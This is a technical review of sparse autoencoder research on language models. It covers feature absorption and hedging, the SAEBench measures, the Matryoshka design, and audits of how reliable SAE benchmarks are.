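Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a simple case of splitting in a Gemma Scope SAE, where one latent fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens that start with a capital "L". They don't consider this kind of splitting a problem, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the concept.

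Feature absorption is worse because it leaves gaps that are hard to notice. In another Gemma Scope SAE, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seems to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such tokens but not on "short". Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", fires there instead.

Chanin and colleagues checked that latent 1085 also carries the missing information about the first letter. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the subject model's activations, to find the direction for "starts with S". Latent 1085 points along this direction only about a fifth as much as latent 6510, but on "short" it fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction. Switching off latent 1085 strongly reduced Gemma's ability to name the first letter, but had no significant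 effect when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the latent's direction.

### Why a sparsity objective rewards absorption

Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are two perpendicular directions of length 1. The activation for "sand" contains only the first, so it is (1, 0). The activation for "short" contains both, so it is (1, 1). An SAE with one latent for each direction gives the result that people want, but another SAE can reconstruct both words just as well:

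| Token | Latents with separate directions | Latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "sand" | S = 1, short = 0 | S = 1, short = 0 |
| "short" | S = 1, short = 1 | S = 0, short = 1.41 |

With absorption, the decoder direction of the "short" latent is (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the two features. At an activation of 1.41, this latent reconstructs (1, 1) on its own. The encoder row of the S latent becomes (1, −1), which gives a signal of 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short".

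Both SAEs have zero error, but absorption reduces the number of active latents on "short" from two to one and the sum of their activations from 2 to 1.41. Absorption therefore lowers both an L1 penalty and a fixed penalty per active latent. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent that can lower the error. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in TopK SAEs too.

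Training can also reach absorption gradually. If the "short" latent absorbs half of the S direction, the sum of activations on "short" has already fallen to 1.62. Chanin and colleagues similarly prove that, for decoder columns of any length, the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases, as long as the specific feature sometimes occurs and never occurs without the general one.

They also trained a small SAE on artificial data with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever both were present. If the general feature's strength varied, absorption was only partial, and its latent fired at about 0.22 instead of 1.

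Extra width can make absorption worse by adding latents that can absorb a more general one. A narrow SAE may have no latent for "short", so its S latent has to fire on that word. Once a wider SAE has a latent for "short", that latent can absorb the S feature, and the S latent no longer has to fire. The same can happen with every other S-word that gets its own latent. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in the wider ones and in those with a lower L0. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general latent doesn't fire at all and a single other latent clearly replaces it.

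L0 also changes the kind of mistake that first-letter latents make. At a low L0 they are usually right when they fire but miss many tokens that start with their letter. They catch more of these tokens as L0 rises, but also fire on tokens that start with other letters. These latents did not match the accuracy of the linear probe in any of the SAEs.

### SAEBench: eight measures and seven designs

Splitting and absorption make it risky to judge SAEs by reconstruction alone. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to test them on eight measures. Four of these came up earlier: loss recovered, automated interpretability (whether a latent's description predicts where it fires), sparse probing (whether a single latent detects a known concept) and RAVEL (whether an edit changes one fact and leaves others alone). The other four are:

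- **Feature absorption** measures how much of a first-letter feature is carried by latents other than the main ones for that letter, including cases of partial absorption.
- **Unlearning** tests whether suppressing selected latents makes the subject model worse at questions about dangerous biology but not at other questions.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as gender and profession, and tests whether switching off a few latents removes the unwanted one.
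- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** tests whether switching off the latents for one class harms the classifier for that class more than the classifiers for other classes.

The seven designs are ReLU, Gated, TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, P-anneal (which gradually changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training) and Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues aimed for six L0 values between 20 and 640 at each of the collection's three widths. They focus on the Gemma-2-2B results because the smaller Pythia-160M probably represents many of the test concepts too weakly.

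### How the scores change with width and L0

For the designs other than Matryoshka, the main trends are:

| Measure | With more width | With a higher L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Automated interpretability | Better | Often worse |
| Sparse probing | Little change | Little change, sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
| Feature absorption | Worse | Better |
| SCR | Worse for most designs | Sometimes best at a moderate L0 |
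| TPP | Worse in Gemma Scope SAEs | Better |

RAVEL scores also rise with L0. Unlearning scores depend heavily on the layer. In the deepest Gemma Scope layers that Karvonen and colleagues tested, they were close to zero at every width. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which have up to 1 million latents, show the same trade-off as the smaller SAEBench collection. As width grows, reconstruction and automated interpretability improve, but absorption, SCR and TPP get worse.

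No L0 was best on every measure. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise, but scores on TPP and RAVEL were best above 400, where each token activates far more latents than people would want to inspect.

The decline in SCR generally persisted when the researchers varied the number of latents they switched off, usually 20, from 5 to 500. This makes feature splitting a more likely cause than the fixed number being a smaller share of a wider SAE. If 15 latents carry gender in a narrow SAE and 60 carry it in a wide one, switching off 20 can remove the whole concept from the narrow SAE but only part of it from the wide one. ReLU was an exception, with SCR scores that improved between 16,384 and 65,536 latents but were still the lowest of any design.

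### Why descriptions can improve while latents get less reliable

Wider SAEs do better on automated interpretability and worse on absorption, but the two tests detect different mistakes. In SAEBench's interpretability test, a language model reads 14 texts and predicts which ones activate the latent. Ten are random, and the other four come from texts that activate it. A latent for "starts with S" that fails to activate on "short" can still score well, because the 14 texts are unlikely to reveal that failure.

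The test can also miss descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a latent that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" scored high on an earlier automated test because it correctly predicted all the places where the latent fired. They warn that this problem gets worse as latents become more specific. SAEBench's random texts would rarely contain "stop", so they wouldn't reveal this mistake either. Some of the improvement with width may therefore come from inflated scores for specific latents.

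Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested directly whether latents fail to fire on texts similar to those that activate them. They showed a language model 15 texts that activate a latent and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The method doesn't require a description of the latent, so a bad description can't lower the score.

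Across 29 Gemma Scope SAEs on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with 1 million. Latents in the widest SAEs therefore failed to fire on about twice as many of the new texts. At a given width, SAEs with a higher L0 had higher sensitivity. Sensitivity also fell as width increased for all seven SAEBench designs, including Matryoshka.

A latent can be easy to describe and still have low sensitivity. In one SAE with 1 million latents, 1,347 latents scored at least 0.9 on automated interpretability, but 82 of them fired on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

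One objection is that the new texts may differ from the originals in a way that affects whether the latent activates. To check, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that had activated it. The raters judged 79% of the failed texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate the latent. So flawed texts probably don't explain most of the failures. But a latent could still depend on a detail that neither the raters nor the language model detected, and latents in wider SAEs tend to be more specific.

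The researchers also had to exclude 51% of latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at 1 million, mainly because these latents fired too rarely or stopped firing when the text was shortened. The decline persisted after the researchers controlled for how often latents fire, but the test provides little evidence about the rarest latents, which are an important reason for using a wide SAE.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) measures the sensitivity of rare and common latents in TopK SAEs on GPT-2. After 10 million training tokens, the sensitivity of rare latents was 0.650 at a width of 3,072 and 0.585 at 12,288. For common latents, it was 0.998 and 0.956. The drop for rare latents was only 0.009 after 200,000 tokens, so it grew with training over this range. However, because k increased along with width, the experiment can't show how much of the drop was due to width alone.

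The evidence suggests that width makes an SAE more useful for finding concepts than for ruling them out. A wider SAE is more likely to have a latent for a rare concept, and that latent is usually easier to describe. But a wider SAE gives weaker evidence than a narrower one that a request is harmless when its latent for harmful requests does not activate.

### Does better reconstruction improve the latents?

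Replacing ReLU with a newer design improves more than reconstruction. In SAEBench, all the other designs beat ReLU on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP as well as on loss recovered. Gao and colleagues also found that token patterns explained TopK latents better than ReLU latents at the same width and a similar L0. The patterns correctly predicted over 1.5 times as large a share of activations for TopK latents as for ReLU latents, with only slightly more false alarms.

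With 65,536 latents and an L0 above 200, ReLU had the best scores of all on sparse probing, its one success. Gao and colleagues had found that TopK generally did better than ReLU on their own probing test, so the two results conflict on which design better isolates known concepts.

The absorption ranking also depended on how well the ReLU SAEs were trained. In the first version of SAEBench, from December 2024, ReLU SAEs seemed to have less absorption than other designs. After the researchers improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. In the March 2025 update, the researchers attributed the earlier result to a high share of dead latents. This fits the explanation for why width increases absorption, since a dead latent can't take over cases from a more general one. A low absorption score can therefore be a sign of wasted width.

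Among the newer designs, reconstruction is a poor predictor of the other measures. Karvonen and colleagues found that it was often difficult to distinguish on SAEBench between TopK, BatchTopK, P-anneal, Gated and JumpReLU, all of which were designed to improve reconstruction at a given sparsity. The differences that did appear didn't always match differences in reconstruction. For example, Gated recovered more of the loss than P-anneal, but P-anneal consistently had less absorption.

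This is expected from the worked example, where the SAEs with and without absorption both had zero error. Lowering error alone therefore doesn't favor the more interpretable SAE. Avoiding absorption requires an objective that treats the two differently. The Matryoshka design has such an objective, and it did best on several SAEBench measures despite slightly worse reconstruction.

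## What does the Matryoshka design change?

The Matryoshka design nests several SAEs of increasing size inside one another, like Russian dolls, and trains each to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it.

Two projects arrived at the idea independently in December 2024 and gave it the same name. Noa Nabeshima's *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* targeted feature absorption and what Nabeshima calls fragmentation, two problems that appear as SAEs get wider. In fragmentation, a general concept such as "female names" can break up into many specific latents, with none left for the whole concept. Bart Bussmann, the lead author of the BatchTopK paper, headed the other project. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues then published joint results in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

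### A loss for every prefix

The latents of an ordinary SAE have no particular order. A Matryoshka SAE numbers them and defines several prefixes, each consisting of the first so many latents. The main SAEs of Bussmann and colleagues have 65,536 latents and five prefixes, which contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. Each training step works as follows:

1. The encoder computes all the signals, and BatchTopK keeps the largest ones, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.
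2. The decoder rebuilds each activation using only the active latents among the first 2,048.
3. It adds the contribution of the next 4,096 latents, which gives a second reconstruction, and continues until it has five.
4. The loss adds up the squared errors of all five reconstructions.

Loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + ‖x − x̂₃‖² + ‖x − x̂₄‖² + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

Here x̂₁ is the reconstruction from the smallest prefix, and x̂₅ is the one from all the latents. The full loss also includes the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. With a single prefix, the model would be an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

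The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five terms, and in one of those terms they must reconstruct every activation alone. With so few latents, it helps to cover common concepts. A latent for a concept that appears on 5% of tokens can lower the error on 500 times as many tokens as one for a concept that appears on 0.01%. Latents in the last group contribute to only one term and can specialise in whatever the earlier latents don't reconstruct.

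This division of labour appears in a smaller SAE that Bussmann and colleagues trained, with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32. On an average token, 22 of the 32 active latents come from the first 2,304 and three come from the last 18,432. An average latent in the first group therefore fires about once every 100 tokens, compared with about once every 6,000 in the last group.

### Why absorption stops paying

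In the earlier example, the activation is (1, 0) for "sand" and (1, 1) for "short". Suppose the first prefix contains only the S latent and the second contains both latents. On "sand", the S latent rebuilds the activation exactly with or without absorption, so absorption can affect reconstruction only on "short".

With separate directions, the S latent fires on "short" and gives (1, 0) on its own, which leaves an error of 1. With absorption, it stays silent and gives (0, 0), which leaves an error of 2. Both SAEs are exact once they can use the second latent. If each active latent also costs 0.4, the losses on "short" are:

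| Latents | Error of first prefix | Error of full SAE | Active latents | Ordinary loss | Matryoshka loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Absorption | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 2.4 |

Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now adds 1 to the error, so it lowers the total loss only if the sparsity penalty per active latent is greater than 1. With BatchTopK, absorption helps only if the latent that takes the freed place lowers the summed error by more than 1.

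The design protects against absorption only between latents in different groups. If the S latent and the "short" latent are in the same group, every prefix contains both or neither, so absorption lowers the training loss just as it does in an ordinary SAE.

### Worse reconstruction, better latents

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had latents for both names and a general one that still fired on them. This is a single hand-picked example, but it shows the intended behaviour in a real language model.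 The design also recovered the true features in a test on synthetic data.

The main comparison used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and 500 million training tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |

The Matryoshka design raises unexplained variance from 28% to 30%, a relative increase of about 7%. This loss is small in percentage points but larger when converted to width. Judging by how fast error falls with width for TopK SAEs on the same layer, a BatchTopK SAE with a little over half as many latents would reconstruct about as well. Because the published percentages are rounded, the Matryoshka SAE could have anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.4 times as many latents as that BatchTopK SAE. Its width-equivalent gain is therefore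 below 1, and anyone who ranked designs by reconstruction would have rejected it.

The Matryoshka design did better on most other measures. It beat all six rival designs on SCR and TPP, the two tests of whether a few latents isolate a concept. On sparse probing, it beat BatchTopK at every L0 and all the other designs at low L0. Its automated interpretability score was about the same as BatchTopK's.

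Bussmann and colleagues also tested how much the latents share with one another. They trained a second SAE to reconstruct the decoder directions of the first, using a quarter as many latents, with about four active for each direction. High explained variance means that many of the first SAE's latents combine the same underlying parts. At the largest width, the second SAE explained 55% of the variance in BatchTopK directions and 42% in Matryoshka directions.

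At higher L0 values, the Matryoshka reconstructions had larger squared error than the BatchTopK ones but damaged Gemma's predictions about as little. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the Matryoshka latents may capture more of what Gemma uses. But at high L0 most designs do about equally well on prediction loss, so matching BatchTopK there isn't strong evidence of better latents.

The absorption result is also limited because the test covers only first letters. These are very common concepts, so they are likely to get latents in an early group, and the result is weaker evidence about moderately general concepts. The gains on SCR and TPP are more reassuring because those tests use other kinds of concept. In a separate test on a chess-playing model, the Matryoshka SAEs were no better than the other designs at finding known board features, and slightly worse at high L0. The chess model's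 activations have only 512 dimensions, so a high L0 is a much larger share of them than in Gemma.

### What happens when a Matryoshka SAE gets wider

In Karvonen and colleagues' SAEBench comparison, Matryoshka ranked fifth of seven designs on loss recovered when L0 was below 100, ahead of only P-anneal and ReLU. At L0 between 40 and 200, it scored best on five of the eight measures: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. It beat the other designs by 30–40% on absorption and SCR. Above an L0 of 200, it was often no better than them.

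This is only partly an independent confirmation, because Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers, and Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests and compared their results against its trained SAEs.

Matryoshka's advantage grew with width. Between 4,096 and 65,536 latents, its absorption got only slightly worse and its SCR scores generally rose, unlike those of most other designs. Karvonen and colleagues think it avoids much of the feature splitting because it keeps latents at several levels of generality.

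Widening a Matryoshka SAE mostly adds latents to the later groups, and the loss would rise if these latents took cases away from a general one. This lets researchers add width to find rarer concepts with less damage to the common ones. So whether extra width makes the latents more useful depends partly on the training objective.

Even with the Matryoshka design, sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider. The design's advantage may also depend on the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit on SCR for Pythia-160M, though SCR may be a poor test on such a small model.

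### The price of nesting

Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE. In that time, someone could probably train a BatchTopK SAE with more latents, which would reconstruct better still but would also tend to have more absorption.

The number of prefixes and their sizes are choices that the data doesn't settle. Bussmann and colleagues tried several alternatives, mostly on SAEs with 65,536 latents and a shorter run of 200 million tokens:

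| Change | What improved | What got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Three prefixes | Loss recovered | Absorption, SCR |
| Ten prefixes | Absorption, slightly | Loss recovered, automated interpretability |
| Less weight on small prefixes | Prediction loss, to about BatchTopK's level | Absorption, SCR |
| Early latents trained only on their own prefix's error | Absorption at low L0 | Loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR |

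Drawing the prefix sizes at random during training gave similar or slightly worse results. Most of these changes trade better reconstruction for less clean latents, or the reverse. Five prefixes seem a reasonable compromise, but the tests covered only one layer of one model.

A low L0 may also put latents in the later groups at greater risk of dying. These groups already have few active latents per token, and lowering L0 leaves them with even fewer examples to learn from. The auxiliary loss from TopK is meant to keep latents from dying, but the four smaller reconstructions don't help train the largest group, so its latents have the least to train on.

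### Feature hedging

A more basic objection is that the smallest prefix is itself a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs can mix correlated concepts. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes how this happens. When an SAE has a latent for only one of two correlated concepts, that latent's direction also includes part of the other, because this lowers the average error.

In the S example, suppose the SAE has one latent, and one S-word in five is "short". If the latent points exactly along the S direction, the error is 0 on "sand" and 1 on "short", or 0.20 on average. Tilting it 13 degrees towards "short" raises the error on "sand" to 0.05 but lowers it on "short" to 0.55, which brings the average down to 0.15. The lowest error therefore comes from a latent that mostly represents "starts with S" but also includes "short" at about a quarter of the strength.

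Chanin and colleagues found the same ratio when they trained a one-latent SAE on artificial data with these proportions. A stronger L1 penalty didn't help, because the tilted latent fires on the same words as before. If the second concept is less likely when the first is present, the latent includes a negative component of the second. Giving the SAE a second latent fixed the problem when the two concepts were merely correlated, so that either could occur without the other.

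Hedging and absorption are therefore different faults with different causes:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few latents | Pressure to lower squared error |
| The second concept | Has its own latent | Has no latent |
| Effect on the first latent | It fails to fire on some cases | Its direction includes part of the second concept |
| When it gets worse | In wider SAEs | In narrower SAEs |
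| What it requires | One concept implies the other | Any correlation between the two |

Making an SAE narrower to avoid absorption increases hedging. Even SAEs with millions of latents miss many concepts, and most concepts are correlated with others, so Chanin and colleagues expect some hedging in every SAE trained on a language model.

To measure hedging, they trained an SAE on 250 million tokens, made a copy with 64 extra latents, and trained both versions on another 250 million tokens. If an old latent had been hedging, adding a new latent for the missing concept should remove that concept's component from the old latent's direction. The score is how far the old latents' directions moved along the new latents' directions, minus how far they moved along 64 random directions.

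On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, hedging was much higher at widths of 4,096 and below than in wider SAEs, but it was still above zero at 65,536, the largest width tested. The random directions are a fairly weak control, because trained latents tend to point in the directions where activations vary most, and old latents might drift that way even without hedging. The steep fall with width is therefore better evidence of hedging than the small amount measured at 65,536.

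In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to fire on style sheet links in web pages. The old latent that changed most in the expected direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in these links but also has other uses. The theory predicts this relationship between a general latent and a more specific one.

The result suggests that the smallest prefixes of Matryoshka SAEs are in the range of widths where hedging is worst. In the standard setup, the smallest prefix is one thirty-second of the full width, which is 128 latents in an SAE with 4,096 and 2,048 in one with 65,536. The inner SAEs get wider as the full SAE does, which may be another reason why the design improves with width. But having such small prefixes also means that the general latents, which the design is supposed to protect from absorption, are the most exposed to hedging.

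### Balancing the two faults

Absorption and hedging change the encoder in opposite ways. In the absorption example, the S latent's encoder row was (1, −1), with a negative amount of "short". Hedging adds a positive amount. Chanin and colleagues therefore tried to make them cancel by giving each prefix a weight:

Loss = β₁‖x − x̂₁‖² + β₂‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + β₅‖x − x̂₅‖²

This is the original Matryoshka loss when every β is 1, and the ordinary SAE loss when only the last β is above zero. In a toy model with one general concept and three equally common special cases, a weight of 0.25 on the inner prefix gave an almost perfect result, though training started from the correct solution, which made a good result easier to reach. When the special cases had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them. The best compromise left slight hedging of the most common case and slight absorption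 of the rarest.

They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B, using prefixes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds. The best results on TPP, sparse probing and feature splitting came from setting each prefix's weight to about 0.75 times that of the next larger prefix, which gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1. These SAEs did better on those measures than both the ordinary design and the original Matryoshka design, and still did well on absorption. SCR scores were better with larger weights on the small prefixes. The researchers couldn't explain why SCR differed from TPP, since the two should measure much the same thing.

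Bussmann and colleagues found that giving small prefixes less weight made the latents worse, but they reduced the weights much further, which may explain the different result. They made each weight proportional to the number of latents that the prefix adds, which gives about 0.06, 0.12, 0.24, 0.47 and 1 for the standard five prefixes. Both papers also found that SCR got worse with less weight on the small prefixes.

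### Later variants and releases

Two runs of Matryoshka training can still learn different latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that nesting encourages general early latents but doesn't guarantee that the same useful ones appear in every run or at every sparsity. It proposes an additional training method to make them more stable.

If the only goal is to have SAEs of several sizes, pruning an ordinary SAE may be simpler than Matryoshka training. In *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, Peter and Søgaard (2025) found that the importance of latents in an ordinary SAE follows a power law, so a small share of them matter far more than the rest. Removing the least important latents therefore gives a smaller usable SAE. Peter and Søgaard compare this method with training nested SAEs jointly.

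*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* takes the idea beyond language models. It uses a design inspired by Matryoshka learning on CLIP, a model that relates images to text.

Several open collections now use the design. One covers the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-1B, with 32,768 latents per SAE and 750 million training tokens. Its smallest prefix has only 128 latents, which makes the most common features easier to study but probably increases hedging. Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, its December 2025 collection for the Gemma 3 models, saying that it finds more useful concepts and fixes some flaws of the original Gemma Scope SAEs.

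## Can the benchmarks tell a better autoencoder from a worse one?

The case for the Matryoshka design rests on benchmark scores, because its reconstruction is slightly worse than BatchTopK's. Researchers usually score each SAE only once, so a small lead could be luck. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines how far such scores can be trusted. Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of its tests: automated interpretability, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing, one with 5 datasets and a newer one with 113. Chanin left out the feature absorption test because it measures one specific fault.

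### Scoring the same autoencoder five times

SAEBench tests involve random choices, such as which latents to describe. Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE with 65,536 latents five times and changed only the random seed, so any difference between the scores is noise. The standard deviation s of the five scores then gives the gap that two SAEs need, if each is scored once, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation:

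Smallest reliable difference ≈ 3.93 × s

The factor is √2 × 2.78. The √2 accounts for the noise in both scores, and 2.78 is the 95% multiplier when s is estimated from only five runs. The table gives this difference for several measures, along with the average scores of two Gemma Scope SAEs.

| Measure | 16,384 latents | 65,536 latents | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
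| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement score | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents switched off | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.039 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is larger than either SAE's score.

We can apply these thresholds to the sparse probing scores of the BatchTopK SAEs that Ghosh and colleagues trained on different amounts of data. The gain from the smallest run to the largest was 0.033, just under the threshold of 0.035, so scoring each SAE once can't establish that it's real. But the gain would pass the threshold of 0.016 that we get from Chanin's narrower SAE, whose scores were less noisy. The drop of 0.058 between 25 and 50 million activations is above both thresholds, so scoring noise probably doesn't explain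 it. Randomness in training still might, and rescoring the same SAEs can't tell us whether it does.

A repeatable difference can also depend on the choice of datasets. With 5 datasets, the narrower SAE in the table leads by 0.034. Each score is an average of five runs, and a gap of about 0.013 between such averages is enough to count as repeatable. The lead is therefore real on those 5 datasets, but it disappears with 113.

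### Telling variants of one design apart

To measure the randomness in training, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design on Gemma-2-2B, each with three random seeds. The SAEs drew new prefix sizes at every training step, and the variants differed only in how many they drew, from one to four. Chanin then calculated 34 scores, counting the same test at different settings separately, and split the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the training seed, and fluctuation within a run.

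The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 metrics. Chance would reach that 20% level less than once in 1,000 times. Four of the seven measure reconstruction or the share of live latents. The other three are RAVEL's disentanglement score and the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one and with five latents. On the 5-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the training seed for 71%. Such seed noise could easily produce the drop that Ghosh and colleagues saw.

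The four variants may have equally good latents, so this doesn't prove that the other 27 scores are bad. Reconstruction error ranked the variants in the same order with every seed, but that ranking is little evidence of how interpretable they are. The result does show that one training run per variant isn't enough to identify the best one with these tests.

Rankings from different measures agree more when the SAEs differ more. Chanin also trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with k set to 50 and 100. The average correlation between rankings was 0.44 for these four SAEs, compared with 0.08 for the four Matryoshka variants. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones.

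### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin scored the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at 28 points during their training on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's disentanglement score all improved. For all four SAEs, TPP improved when the test switched off ten latents or fewer but got worse when it switched off 50 or more. With 20 latents switched off, SCR fell by 0.065 to 0.070 per billion tokens in both BatchTopK SAEs.

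Chanin takes these falls as a sign that the tests are faulty, since a trained SAE ought to be better than a barely trained one. But the latents could really be getting worse in some respects. For example, Ghosh and colleagues found that absorption increases with more training data. To decide between these explanations, we need SAEs whose quality we know.

### A benchmark with known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 features, each a known direction in a 768-dimensional space. On average, 34 features are active at once, and their individual frequencies range from 0.05% to 40% of samples. Of these features, 10,880 are arranged in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only when its parent does, and features with the same parent never fire together, just as a golden retriever must be a dog and a dog can't also be a bird.

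The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. Two scores compare them with the truth:

- **MCC** (mean correlation coefficient) pairs each latent with a different feature so that the total overlap is as large as possible, then averages the cosine similarities, ignoring their sign. It measures whether the directions are right.
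- **F1** treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature. It combines precision P (how often the feature is present when the latent fires) and recall R (how often the latent fires when the feature is present) as 2PR/(P + R). A latent with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.8 scores 0.85.

Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and the best F1, which peaked at about 0.88, but explained relatively little of the variance. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly on all three measures. For every design, a higher L0 increased recall and lowered precision.

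A design called Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. It finds the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what is left until it has chosen k latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the number of dimensions to see how the designs coped with more overlap between features. As overlap increased, the other designs explained less of the variance, while Matching Pursuit explained more but recovered the features less well. It was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the activation. This result supports the decision by Bricken and colleagues in 2023 to use a simple encoder, since they worried that a stronger one might find features that the subject model doesn't use.

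### Does the benchmark favour Matryoshka?

The Matryoshka design is meant for nested concepts, and SynthSAEBench has many of them. The 4,096 most common features, which an SAE of this width would be expected to learn, all belong to trees. The smallest Matryoshka prefix has 128 latents, the same as the number of trees. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the depth of the trees, the correlations and the firing rates, and Matryoshka generally still outperformed the other designs, but every version of the benchmark had a hierarchy.

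A synthetic test without a hierarchy gave a different ranking. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on activations generated from 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs all explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them common ones. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three recovered almost none.

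This test is harder in one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. Two random directions typically overlap by about 0.10 in its 100 dimensions, compared with 0.036 in SynthSAEBench's 768. Its 20 active features together typically give an absent feature a false signal about 45% as strong as a real one. In SynthSAEBench the figure is about 21%. Only BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka were in both tests, so there is no SynthSAEBench result to compare with TopK's success here. Matryoshka's lead seems to depend on how hierarchical the features are. Concepts in language are often hierarchical, but nobody has measured how closely a real model's features resemble these trees.

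### Which tests track the truth?

In the audit, Chanin built synthetic versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP, and compared their scores with MCC across 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The SAEs covered five designs and seven L0 values. For features among the 4,096 most common, the rank correlations were:

| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features (1, 4 and 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
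| TPP (10, 100 and 500 latents) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100 and 500 latents) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing agrees reasonably well with the ground truth, but it doesn't separate good SAEs from very good ones. Probes using 16 latents were over 99% accurate on single features for almost every trained SAE, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

A more serious problem with SCR is that it can score trained SAEs above a perfect one. Chanin also tested a perfect SAE that uses the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most common features. With ten latents switched off, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher. The perfect SAE has no absorption between those features, so worsening latents can't fully explain low SCR scores. Chanin recommends using neither SCR nor TPP. Automated interpretability and RAVEL need real text or a real model, so this method can't test them.

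The audit weakens part of the case for Matryoshka, because its gains on SCR and TPP are now only weak evidence that it is a better autoencoder. The audit may also explain why different weights for the Matryoshka prefixes scored best on the two tests.

### What a wrong L0 does to the latents

A well-designed SAE can still learn bad latents if its L0 is wrong. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK SAEs on artificial data with 50 perpendicular features, with an average of 11 active at a time. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent included parts of other features. With an L0 of 18, many latents were correct and others were mixtures of features.

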